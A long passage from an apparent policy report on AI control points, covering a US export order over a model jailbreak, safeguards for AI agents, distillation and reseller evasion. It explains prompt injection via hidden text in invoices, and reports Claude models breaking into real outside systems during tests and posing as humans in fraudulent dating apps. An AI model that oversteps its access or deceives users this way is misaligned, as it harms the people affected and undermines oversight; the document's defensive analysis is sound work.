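Anthropic itself had supplied much of the case for the order. It had judged the model without safeguards too dangerous to release publicly, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on those safeguards. The Center for AI Safety reasons that if users could easily get past them, Fable 5 might pose the kind of risk that would prompt governments to intervene in any other technology. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a government will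 eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition".

One official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as claiming that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

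The published evidence about the jailbreak doesn't support so strong a description. Anthropic tested the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on other models, and several less capable ones also found them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried could write the single demonstration of an exploit, including one of Anthropic's weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need AI to answer. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

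The government may have had reasons it didn't publish. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would be serious, but Anthropic says nobody raised it during the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Such use would also be a reason to investigate how Anthropic chose its partners, but it would not explain why a Canadian programmer should lose access to Fable 5.

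Critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. An official, however, told Axios that the government had singled out one company because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

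A stronger argument for the order is that officials had to decide within a day. They had a warning from Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud providers, and they could restore access if the warning proved exaggerated, whereas nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank. This might justify a pause of a few days while experts read Amazon's report, but it is a weak reason for cutting off access for 18 days or for sending Anthropic a letter with no details of the concern.

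The order was also badly matched to the danger, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users as the letter required, every American at home could have kept using the technique that had alarmed the government. The general shutdown prevented that, but Lutnick hadn't asked for one. The shutdown also took the models away from defenders and from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them at the time.

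### Why Anthropic couldn't obey more narrowly

Anthropic shut off two models worldwide less than five hours after receiving the letter. It could do this because it had never published the weights.

Cutting off only the people covered by the order was harder. A "foreign person" here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If two French engineers worked in the same Boston office, one with a green card and the other on a temporary visa, only the first could lawfully use Fable 5. None of the companies handling their requests would normally have had the information to tell them apart.

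| Layer | What it shows about the user | Why this doesn't settle nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The paying customer's name and address | The customer is usually a company |
| API | An account, an internet address, perhaps a scrambled user code | One account can serve thousands of people, and an address shows roughly where they are |
| Consumer account | An email address, a payment card, sometimes a photo ID | Most users had shown no ID, and a foreign passport doesn't reveal permanent residence in the US |
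| Employer's login | A name and a role | The employer may have immigration records, but the login doesn't pass them on |

Legion, an American company in California, would have passed any check on the customer, but its Canadian programmers used the same account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the problem goes beyond people who log in directly. A company may have built the model into a sales tool or given it to an AI agent, and its systems may send foreign employees' requests to it automatically. If an agent works overnight on a task set by a team from four countries, it isn't clear whose nationality should count.

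Anthropic could have complied with a narrower order much more easily. It already barred use within China, and an API provider can block internet addresses in particular countries, though some users will disguise where they are. An order limited to the countries in section 744.22 would have fit the regulation better and let most customers keep their access.

The letter of 26 June was workable because it named organisations and explicitly allowed their foreign employees access. Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account, so it could restore Mythos 5 without checking users' nationalities. The same method could not have restored Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a product for hundreds of millions of people. The November rule on rented chips also concerns companies rather than individual users.

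## Where can an organisation that uses AI place its own controls?

Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, but a hospital that uses Claude knows who its staff are, what jobs they do and which records they may open. The hospital can use this knowledge to restrict what the model does inside its systems, even though it can't change the model itself.

These restrictions matter most for AI agents because an agent can act on a mistake, not just give someone a wrong answer as a chatbot would. Agents act by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or pay a bill. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes as a consistent way to find and use outside tools and data. The organisation can check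 each call before it takes effect.

An organisation can't rely on instructions alone to control an AI agent, because text the agent reads while working can change what it does. An attacker might hide a command in an invoice or a web page, which is known as prompt injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents controls designed on the assumption that an attacker has full control of the agent. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that follows its instructions exactly but relies on an out-of-date policy, or uses a tool with wider permissions than the employee it is helping.

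### Four places to check an agent's actions

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for such checks, compares four places to put them. Its ratings are design judgements, not measurements.

| Place | What the organisation has to control | What a check there can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The network | Each tool call and its result | Commands and connections that don't use the tool protocol |
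| Code inside the agent | The agent's software | The user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and each tool call | Any route to a tool that the developers forgot to cover |
| The machine | The operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The purpose of an action, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Hook offered by the vendor | Only its own policy | Whatever the vendor passes on | Any tool call the vendor doesn't submit |

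Suppose a hospital's agent opens a patient's record and then tries to email a summary to an outside address. This could be a leak, or a doctor may have asked for a referral letter. A gateway can link the email to the opened record and block it, but it has no record of the doctor's request unless the application passes it on. A check in the agent's own code has access to the request, so it can let the referral through. But this check runs in the same program as the agent, and a bug or a newly added tool may bypass it.

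On the machine itself, the operating system's kernel performs the check. An agent can hardly avoid this check without breaking into the kernel, but the kernel handles only individual requests to open a file or connect to an address. Errico concludes that kernel checks can enforce fixed bans, such as blocking a known malicious address, but can't judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform offers controls on the machine, with optional monitoring by separate hardware.

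The hospital can't use any of these three places to control an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's machines, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. It can't reroute the traffic between the agent and its tools, add code to the agent or install a monitor beside it. The hospital needs the vendor to provide a hook, a point where the vendor's software pauses before a tool call and waits for a decision from the hospital's policy service. The service can allow the call, refuse it, change its details, send it to a person for approval or hold it until more information arrives.

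A hook is useful only if the vendor's software waits for the answer before making the tool call. Otherwise, the hospital just gets a report of what has already happened. Errico also wants customers to have the option of making calls fail when the policy service is down. Even then, the hospital has to trust the vendor to submit every call.

If the vendor offers no hook, the hospital can still put checks on the systems it lets the agent use. For example, it could limit its records system to releasing one patient's file at a time. But if a doctor pasted text into the conversation, such checks wouldn't stop the agent from posting that text to an outside website, because the hospital controls neither end of that connection.

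Checks at the destination are also useful for self-hosted agents. Podala Narasimha gives an example for Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. In this example, the Kubernetes control server rejects any request from an agent to delete a running service or reduce it to zero copies. The rule applies even if the agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway.

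### Why agents strain rules written for people

Employees often share their own passwords with AI agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by two of the agency's identity specialists. The organisation's logs then record everything the agent does as the employee's actions. Developers also give agents API keys that stay valid for months and are stored unprotected in configuration files.

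Agents make the old problem of excessive permissions more serious. An employee with access to thousands of files may open only a few dozen in a year, but an agent with the same access and a vague instruction may try any route to its goal, and may work much faster. NIST warns that an agent could delete whole datasets, or find a forgotten password and use it to gain further access.

Existing login standards don't fit agents well either. One of the most common is OAuth, which lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application receives a token, a string of characters that stands for the permission. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that OAuth and related standards assume a human user. Organisations that apply OAuth to agents unchanged tend to lose track of who did what, because they either let the agent reuse the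 person's token or give it a broad, fixed key.

An organisation can instead issue a token that names both the person who delegated the task and the agent that will do it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards, recommends this approach. A service can then permit only what both the person and the agent may do. If a clerk may pay invoices and read personnel files, and the agent may pay invoices and read supplier records, then when working for that clerk the agent can only pay invoices.

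### Paying an invoice, step by step

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to pay an $18,400 invoice from a surgical glove supplier. The hospital runs the agent itself and requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000.

The agent first signs in under its own identity. The hospital can then disable a misbehaving agent without locking out the clerk, and its records don't show the clerk as having made payments the clerk never requested. In a similar example from Forkast, a news site, a purchasing agent has a unique cryptographic identity, a named human owner and a list of permitted tasks.

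Next, the hospital's login service issues a token for this payment. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists the OAuth extensions that can do this. One restricts a token to a particular service, another records that the agent is acting for someone else, and a third, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry details such as the account and the amount. The hospital's token lasts ten minutes and allows payments of up to $18,400 to the glove supplier's account. If the agent follows hidden text in the invoice and tries to send $184,000 to a thief, the payment system refuses. But the login service has to take the account number from the hospital's own supplier records. If the agent copied the number from a forged invoice, the token would authorise a payment to the thief.

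The token alone wouldn't stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice within ten minutes, or from avoiding the manager by making two payments of $9,200. The gateway can catch both by comparing each payment with earlier ones. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the system reserves the amount against limits on single payments and running totals, then issues a single-use credential.

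Errico suggests that a policy check could also measure how far an action has strayed from the original request. Software converts the request and the action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and calculates:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. This check might flag an agent that starts reading patient records when it should be paying a bill. It would probably miss a payment to the wrong account, because "pay the glove invoice" means almost the same thing whichever account number follows. The exact limits in the token suit that problem better.

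The invoice is above $10,000, so the payment waits for a manager's approval. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the login service sends the approval request directly to a device the approver has already registered. If the login service also fills in the account and amount itself, a hijacked agent can't show the manager a payment of $184 while requesting $18,400. The manager may also notice a problem the automated checks can't, such as that the gloves never arrived. If the manager doesn't answer in time, Errico recommends refusing the payment.

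The hospital could ask for approval of every payment, but people who get too many prompts stop reading them. NIST compares this to attacks in which hackers send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "allow". A threshold reduces the number of prompts but lets smaller frauds through without human review.

Finally, the gateway logs the action, the clerk, the agent, the rule applied, the approver and the result. In Errico's design it also signs the log entry, so any later change invalidates the signature. This prevents a dispute over who approved the payment, but it doesn't reverse the payment.

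### Agent-identity standards are still in draft

Organisations can already buy much of what the example needs. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in its login service, is generally available. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) dates the release to 1 May 2026 and explains that administrators create agents from a "blueprint" that sets their credentials and policies. Abandoned staff accounts are an old security problem, and agents are much easier to create and forget. Microsoft is testing a policy for agents that nobody uses any more. According to Entradiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, the policy notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

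Standards that would work across different companies' products are less advanced. NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, and a follow-up demonstration project is planned, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's status is still "Soliciting Comments" on NIST's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI). NIST's series of articles on the subject continued in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

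In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines for federal agencies and cloud providers on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens securely, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidelines weren't written only for agents, but a stolen agent token is dangerous for the same reasons as any other.

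In June 2026 a working group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved two official drafts. One covers what should happen when a policy can't allow an action yet because something is missing, such as the manager's approval in the invoice example. The other covers permission to use tools through MCP. The foundation also has a group for discussing AI and identity, but the OpenID Foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* explains that such groups don't write specifications.

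Existing standards can handle an agent that works within one organisation, according to the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*. Delegation through networks of agents is harder. For example, if the hospital's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to check the invoice, and that agent asks a third to look up the tax rules, each needs some of the clerk's authority, preferably less than the one before. *AI Identity* notes that no standard format exists for recording such a chain, and that this gap is holding back adoption by businesses.

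It is also unclear what should happen when the clerk leaves. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November 2026, describes one system that treats the chain as a network of permissions. If someone withdraws one permission, an agent further along keeps its access only if it has another valid route. The accounting firm's agent could therefore keep working for the clerk's colleagues but not for the clerk.

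For now, NIST's concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations and excludes the hardest cases, which are outside agents from untrusted sources. A hospital or bank may have to deal with many of these on its public website.

### Limits on outbound connections

An agent that has read confidential files can do less harm if it can't send anything out. Podala Narasimha builds on an idea popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things at once: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful tools, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of them limits what a successful prompt injection can achieve. The hospital's agent has to read invoices from strangers and use the payment system, so its outside connections are the easiest to remove.

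In Podala Narasimha's design, the network blocks all of an agent's connections by default. Administrators then allow connections only to the gateway, the service that looks up internet addresses, and the model's address. They have to list outside services by name because the numerical addresses behind a name keep changing. Machines that run code written by the agent usually get no outside connection.

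Even a short list of permitted sites is not completely safe. If the list includes a file-sharing service that the hospital uses, an attacker with an account on the same service could receive the stolen files. The gateway therefore has to check what the agent sends as well as where it sends it.

A single network setting can determine whether an AI model is able to reach outside systems. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

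Better-behaved models would have reduced the harm, but an organisation that only uses a model can't retrain it. It can block the agent's connections by default, so that a forgotten setting leaves it with too little access instead of too much. Somebody can also misconfigure the block, so it makes sense to try to reach an outside website from the agent's machine before each test and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

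### Websites that admit or refuse agents

An organisation may also have to deal with other people's agents visiting its website. It can publish a file asking automated visitors to stay away, but they can ignore it. NIST notes that if a customer has given an agent a password, the organisation may struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon alleged that the agent was entering customers' accounts while posing as a person using a browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer.

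Both positions have some merit. The customer has consented, and nobody expects people to tell a shop which browser they use. But Amazon has to deal with the consequences if an agent orders the wrong thing or an attacker hijacks one, and it can't take precautions against an agent it can't identify. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out, because it sells advertising aimed at shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. Apple's security checks and commercial interests are similarly hard to separate.

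With signed identities, a website could at least tell whether a visitor is an agent. The agent's operator attaches a digital signature to each request, and the website checks it against the operator's published key. Visa introduced such a system for payments, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025, according to Forkast. *Provable Authority* explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol also records the customer's authorisation in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction, so an agent can't use permission for one purchase to make another.

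Several companies have competing systems, and a shop won't want to support them all. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, set up working groups on how agents should prove their identity and make payments. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Google had donated its protocol to the alliance and that Mastercard had contributed a framework.

A signature shows who operates an agent but does not guarantee that the agent will behave well. It also makes it easier for a website to refuse every agent except those of its business partners. An operator that expects to be refused has little reason to sign, so most signatures will probably come from agents that websites already welcome.

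### Who sells these controls, and do they work?

Larger companies have been buying start-ups that make tools for controlling AI. Nirmata's *The Cloud Security Playbook for AI Governance* (2026) lists several deals. Veeam, which sells data backup, bought Securiti AI for $1.7 billion in December 2025. The data company Snowflake bought Natoma, which controls agents' access to tools through MCP. The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, which routes and monitors requests to models. SailPoint, an identity company, bought Entro Security, according to SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026).

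Nirmata predicts that buyers will pay most for products that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It cites the precedent of Twistlock, which did this for cloud software and had raised only $63 million from investors when Palo Alto Networks bought it for $410 million in 2019. Nirmata sells enforcement software, so it benefits if people believe the prediction. The recent deals only partly fit it. Portkey and Natoma sit between agents or applications and the systems they use, but Securiti, the only deal for which Nirmata gives a price, was about combining data protection with AI governance.

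The platform owners are in this market too, and Sure lists agent controls from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM, including identities, gateways and registers of the agents in use. A hospital that gets all its agents from one of these companies may not need a separate product, while one that uses several has more reason to buy from an independent seller. That seller may not stay independent for long, though, and Nirmata itself warns that a tool that every action passes through is the hardest kind to replace.

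There is little independent evidence that these products work. Errico proposes basic tests for buyers. In one, the buyer writes a rule forbidding an action, has the agent attempt it, and checks that the action is blocked and the attempt logged. A product that fails this test is useless, but one that passes may still miss an attack that doesn't match any rule. Podala Narasimha works through four attacks on paper and acknowledges not having measured how many attacks the design would stop or how much it would slow an agent down. Benchmark studies cited in the same paper found that agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection even when the model has its own defences. That is a good reason to put controls outside the model, but it doesn't show that any particular product works.

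A convincing trial would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks with and without the product, and count both the attacks the product stopped and the legitimate tasks it blocked. Until such a trial is done, a hospital has more reason to rely on a spending limit or a blocked connection, which its own staff can test, than on software that is supposed to recognise an agent's bad intentions.

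## Where do these control points stop working?

A hospital can restrict its own AI agents, but not a criminal who attacks it using a model that runs somewhere else. For protection from such attacks, it depends on the companies that develop and host models. People can get around those companies by training a copy of a model on its answers, using the model under someone else's name, or downloading a model that nobody controls.

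### Copying a model through its API

AI companies routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can secretly do the same through an API, because API users receive the model's answers even though they can't access its weights.

According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

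Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, the agencies counted billions of tokens across "millions" of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. That interaction count looks low beside Anthropic's figure for Alibaba alone, so the public numbers give only a rough idea of the scale.

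Rate limits do little to prevent this. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

Anthropic's lowest usage tier allows up to 72,000 requests a day. If each exchange was one request, the average account used about 1% of that limit.

Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. One request for Claude to act as a careful data analyst seems harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Other clues include shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical details that match a company's staff. This evidence takes time to build up, and the competitor keeps the answers it has already collected. Avis mentions a researcher's worry that providers can't catch the cleverer attempts without invading everyone's privacy.

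Anthropic also tries to hide the reasoning Claude works through before it answers, which is especially useful for training. One lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract this reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

Keeping the public out seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only approved users can reach. But this restriction also excludes everyone else who might have used the models. Uren makes a similar point about the US government's June order, which probably would have prevented Chinese distillation of Fable and Mythos, but only by effectively keeping everyone from using them.

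### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The US agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, making the weaker claim that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

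None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in April that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to copy a model, but it doesn't measure how much the company gained. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. It may have needed few examples, copied other models or made most of its progress independently. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. That makes the accusation plausible, but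 only Alibaba could measure how much its Qwen models gained from Claude, because that would require training them again without Claude's answers. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls and argues that Chinese progress would look like evidence that they don't work unless distillation is taken into account.

Copying matters for safety even if it explains only some of this progress. Anthropic found that a model distilled from an advanced one can help people gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A classifier that blocks every question about viruses can therefore still let someone copy the general reasoning ability that makes a model useful for working on them, and the original's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

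### Resellers, shell customers and stolen keys

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but people in China can easily buy access. In one Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell it, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that more than 10,800 servers pass on requests while hiding the requests' origin.

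Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes a resale market that serves students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Some customers pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credits, split subscriptions between several people and sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers. Some also charge for an advanced model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Buyers save money by evading access controls that are meant to make evasion expensive, but they give up privacy and can't be sure which model is answering.

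An identity check can establish only who opened the account. Some resellers pass these checks by using forged documents or recruiting people in poorer countries to take them. Anthropic investigated one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for poxvirus research at a laboratory with links to a government. The safety identifiers described earlier would not help here, because the reseller would have to supply them and its business depends on hiding its users.

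Closing accounts has little lasting effect when a reseller has plenty of others. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

Shell customers are organisations that exist mainly to hide who is using a service or why. A Chinese app studio used many throwaway organisations while running more than 20 dating apps in which Claude posed as human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude kept up the pretence even in some conversations where users disclosed serious illness. Anthropic had to look beyond individual conversations to detect the fraud.

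A stolen API key is even harder to deal with, because the customer is real and has done nothing wrong. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole several AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. More thorough vetting of the customer would not have helped. The key's owner may be more likely to notice the misuse, for example from an unexpected bill.

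Providers can do more by targeting what fraudulent accounts share, such as payment methods and relay servers, and by warning each other. Uren doubts that the US government can dismantle such a profitable market, and thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising. Alibaba, for instance, has shares listed in New York. But in June the Trump administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

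### After the weights are public

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor, filter or withdraw the model, and Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable organisation running a model itself. Other companies still have some control:

| Control point | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs, websites that store weights for download | Remove a model or make users register first | People keep the copies they have and can post them elsewhere |
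| Companies that host open models | Screen requests and close accounts | Users can switch to a less careful host or run the model themselves |
| Companies that rent out chips | Shut down a server after a complaint | They usually can't tell which model it runs |
| App stores | Remove harmful apps | Some apps hide features from reviewers, and others are available on the web |
| The target's own defences | Fix flaws, limit access and detect intruders | They protect only the organisations that maintain them |

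A model hub such as Hugging Face has the most influence before many people have copied a model. Later removal mainly inconveniences casual users.

Hosting companies can do more, because large models are expensive to run. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters, the threshold in China's draft export controls, would fill 1,000 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to hold the model. Many people would rather pay a host, which can check their requests much as any API provider can. Smaller models can run on a single server or even a laptop, without a host.

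App stores can act against a finished product no matter which AI model it uses. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of the fake dating apps. The apps' makers had designed them to look different during app store review.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 involved several of these control points. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that they affected 16 firms and about 100,000 people. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, a free, open-source Chinese tool that automates the search for security flaws but needs an AI model to work. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike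 thinks the attacker probably reached this model through a reseller's API.

The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run on other companies' models. Some sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, or Grok 4.6, from xAI. Bot Mutiny says it's unclear which model the others used. Anthropic's classifiers check requests to Claude, so they would not have screened the sessions that used GLM or Grok.

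Hosting arguably gave DeepSeek, xAI and the reseller a chance to stop the attacker, but none of them is known to have done so. The attacker divided the work between several models and reached DeepSeek through the reseller. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, but it will stop an attack only if it does monitor, recognises the attack and wants to stop it.

The case doesn't show that open weights were the problem either. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, but this attacker apparently used a hosted one through an API, which a ban on open weights would not have closed. If every host had refused the attacker, though, running an open-weight model on a rented server would have been an obvious alternative. ARTEX was the open-source component that certainly mattered, and security teams use similar tools to test their own systems.

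Avis's argument that investigators caught the hacker without identity checks also needs qualifying. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 8 October that nobody had been charged and that CrowdStrike couldn't confirm that the personal details in the files were the attacker's.

The banks' own defences may have mattered more than any control on the models. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that AI supplied the skill but weak security let the attacks succeed. CrowdStrike has an interest in saying this because it sells security products, but the uneven damage gives his claim some support. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Better defences could explain the difference, although the attacker may simply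 have found a larger database at Shinhan. At one bank the attacker got in through a service that let brokers check on loan applications, and at another through a system for employees working on their phones.

South Korean regulators are considering whether to relax rules that keep banks' networks separate, so that banks can use AI more in their defences, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). That could help banks find flaws before attackers do, but every new connection also needs protecting.

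### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

If criminals can download a capable model, controls at the API may only inconvenience honest users. This argument is convincing for any crime an open model can already help with. Attackers evidently don't need the most capable model to do serious harm. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, and in one of them criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company.

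The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In February 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed. A ranking doesn't measure the delay, and the gap in hacking ability may differ from the gap in general performance. Anthropic estimated in April that other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

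The reply is that even a short delay gives defenders time to repair their systems. How much it helps depends on how quickly they work. If they fixed 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, 73% would remain after three months and 39% after nine. If they fixed only 2% a month, 83% would remain after nine months, and the delay would have achieved little. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing and Daybreak are therefore a bigger problem for this argument than the existence of open models.

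Distillation can also shorten the delay. In a June letter to US lawmakers, described by Uren, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's copying would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. If one of those companies then published its model's weights, attackers everywhere could use that ability without an API. A provider that wants to give defenders more time has to protect its models' answers as well as their weights.

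The delay gained by keeping a model behind an API is worth less when people can't use it to protect themselves. Banks can use nine months to fix their software, but that time doesn't help people make their photographs safe from apps that produce fake sexual images. For that kind of harm, keeping the model behind an API helps only until an open model can do the same thing.

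## Who can overrule the companies that hold the control points?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later. Amazon had the largest share at the end of 2025, with 28%, compared with 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google.

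These figures cover every kind of cloud service and leave out the data centres that developers build for themselves, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI chips. Newcomers can still grow quickly. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which specialises in AI chips, grew from almost nothing to one of the ten largest cloud providers in two years.

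### Where the machines are

A government can enforce its rules more easily on a data centre in its own territory than on one abroad. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins therefore looked at where the six largest American and Chinese cloud providers offered Nvidia's AI chips as of October 2023. They counted "cloud regions", groups of connected data centres near one city. The H100 was Nvidia's newest chip at the time, the A100 was one generation older and the V100 was two generations older.

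| Countries | Regions with AI chips | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 8 |
| China | 27 | 0 |
| 15 others that had A100s | 36 | 1 |
| 13 others that had only V100s | 16 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 0 |

The study calls countries with chips suited to training advanced models the "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running models the "Compute South". Most countries had neither kind of chip in a public cloud. The numbers are three years old, count cloud regions rather than chips, and omit private clusters and Google's own AI chips. But the experts interviewed for the study thought American regions had more chips than others, so the real gap was probably wider.

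A country can host AI chips without having final authority over them. Chile had one cloud region with AI chips in 2023, and its government could have sent inspectors there, but the company running it was American or Chinese and also had to obey its home government. The November 2026 US rule on rented chips similarly reaches data centres in Malaysia through the companies that supply them.

### Amazon's overlapping roles

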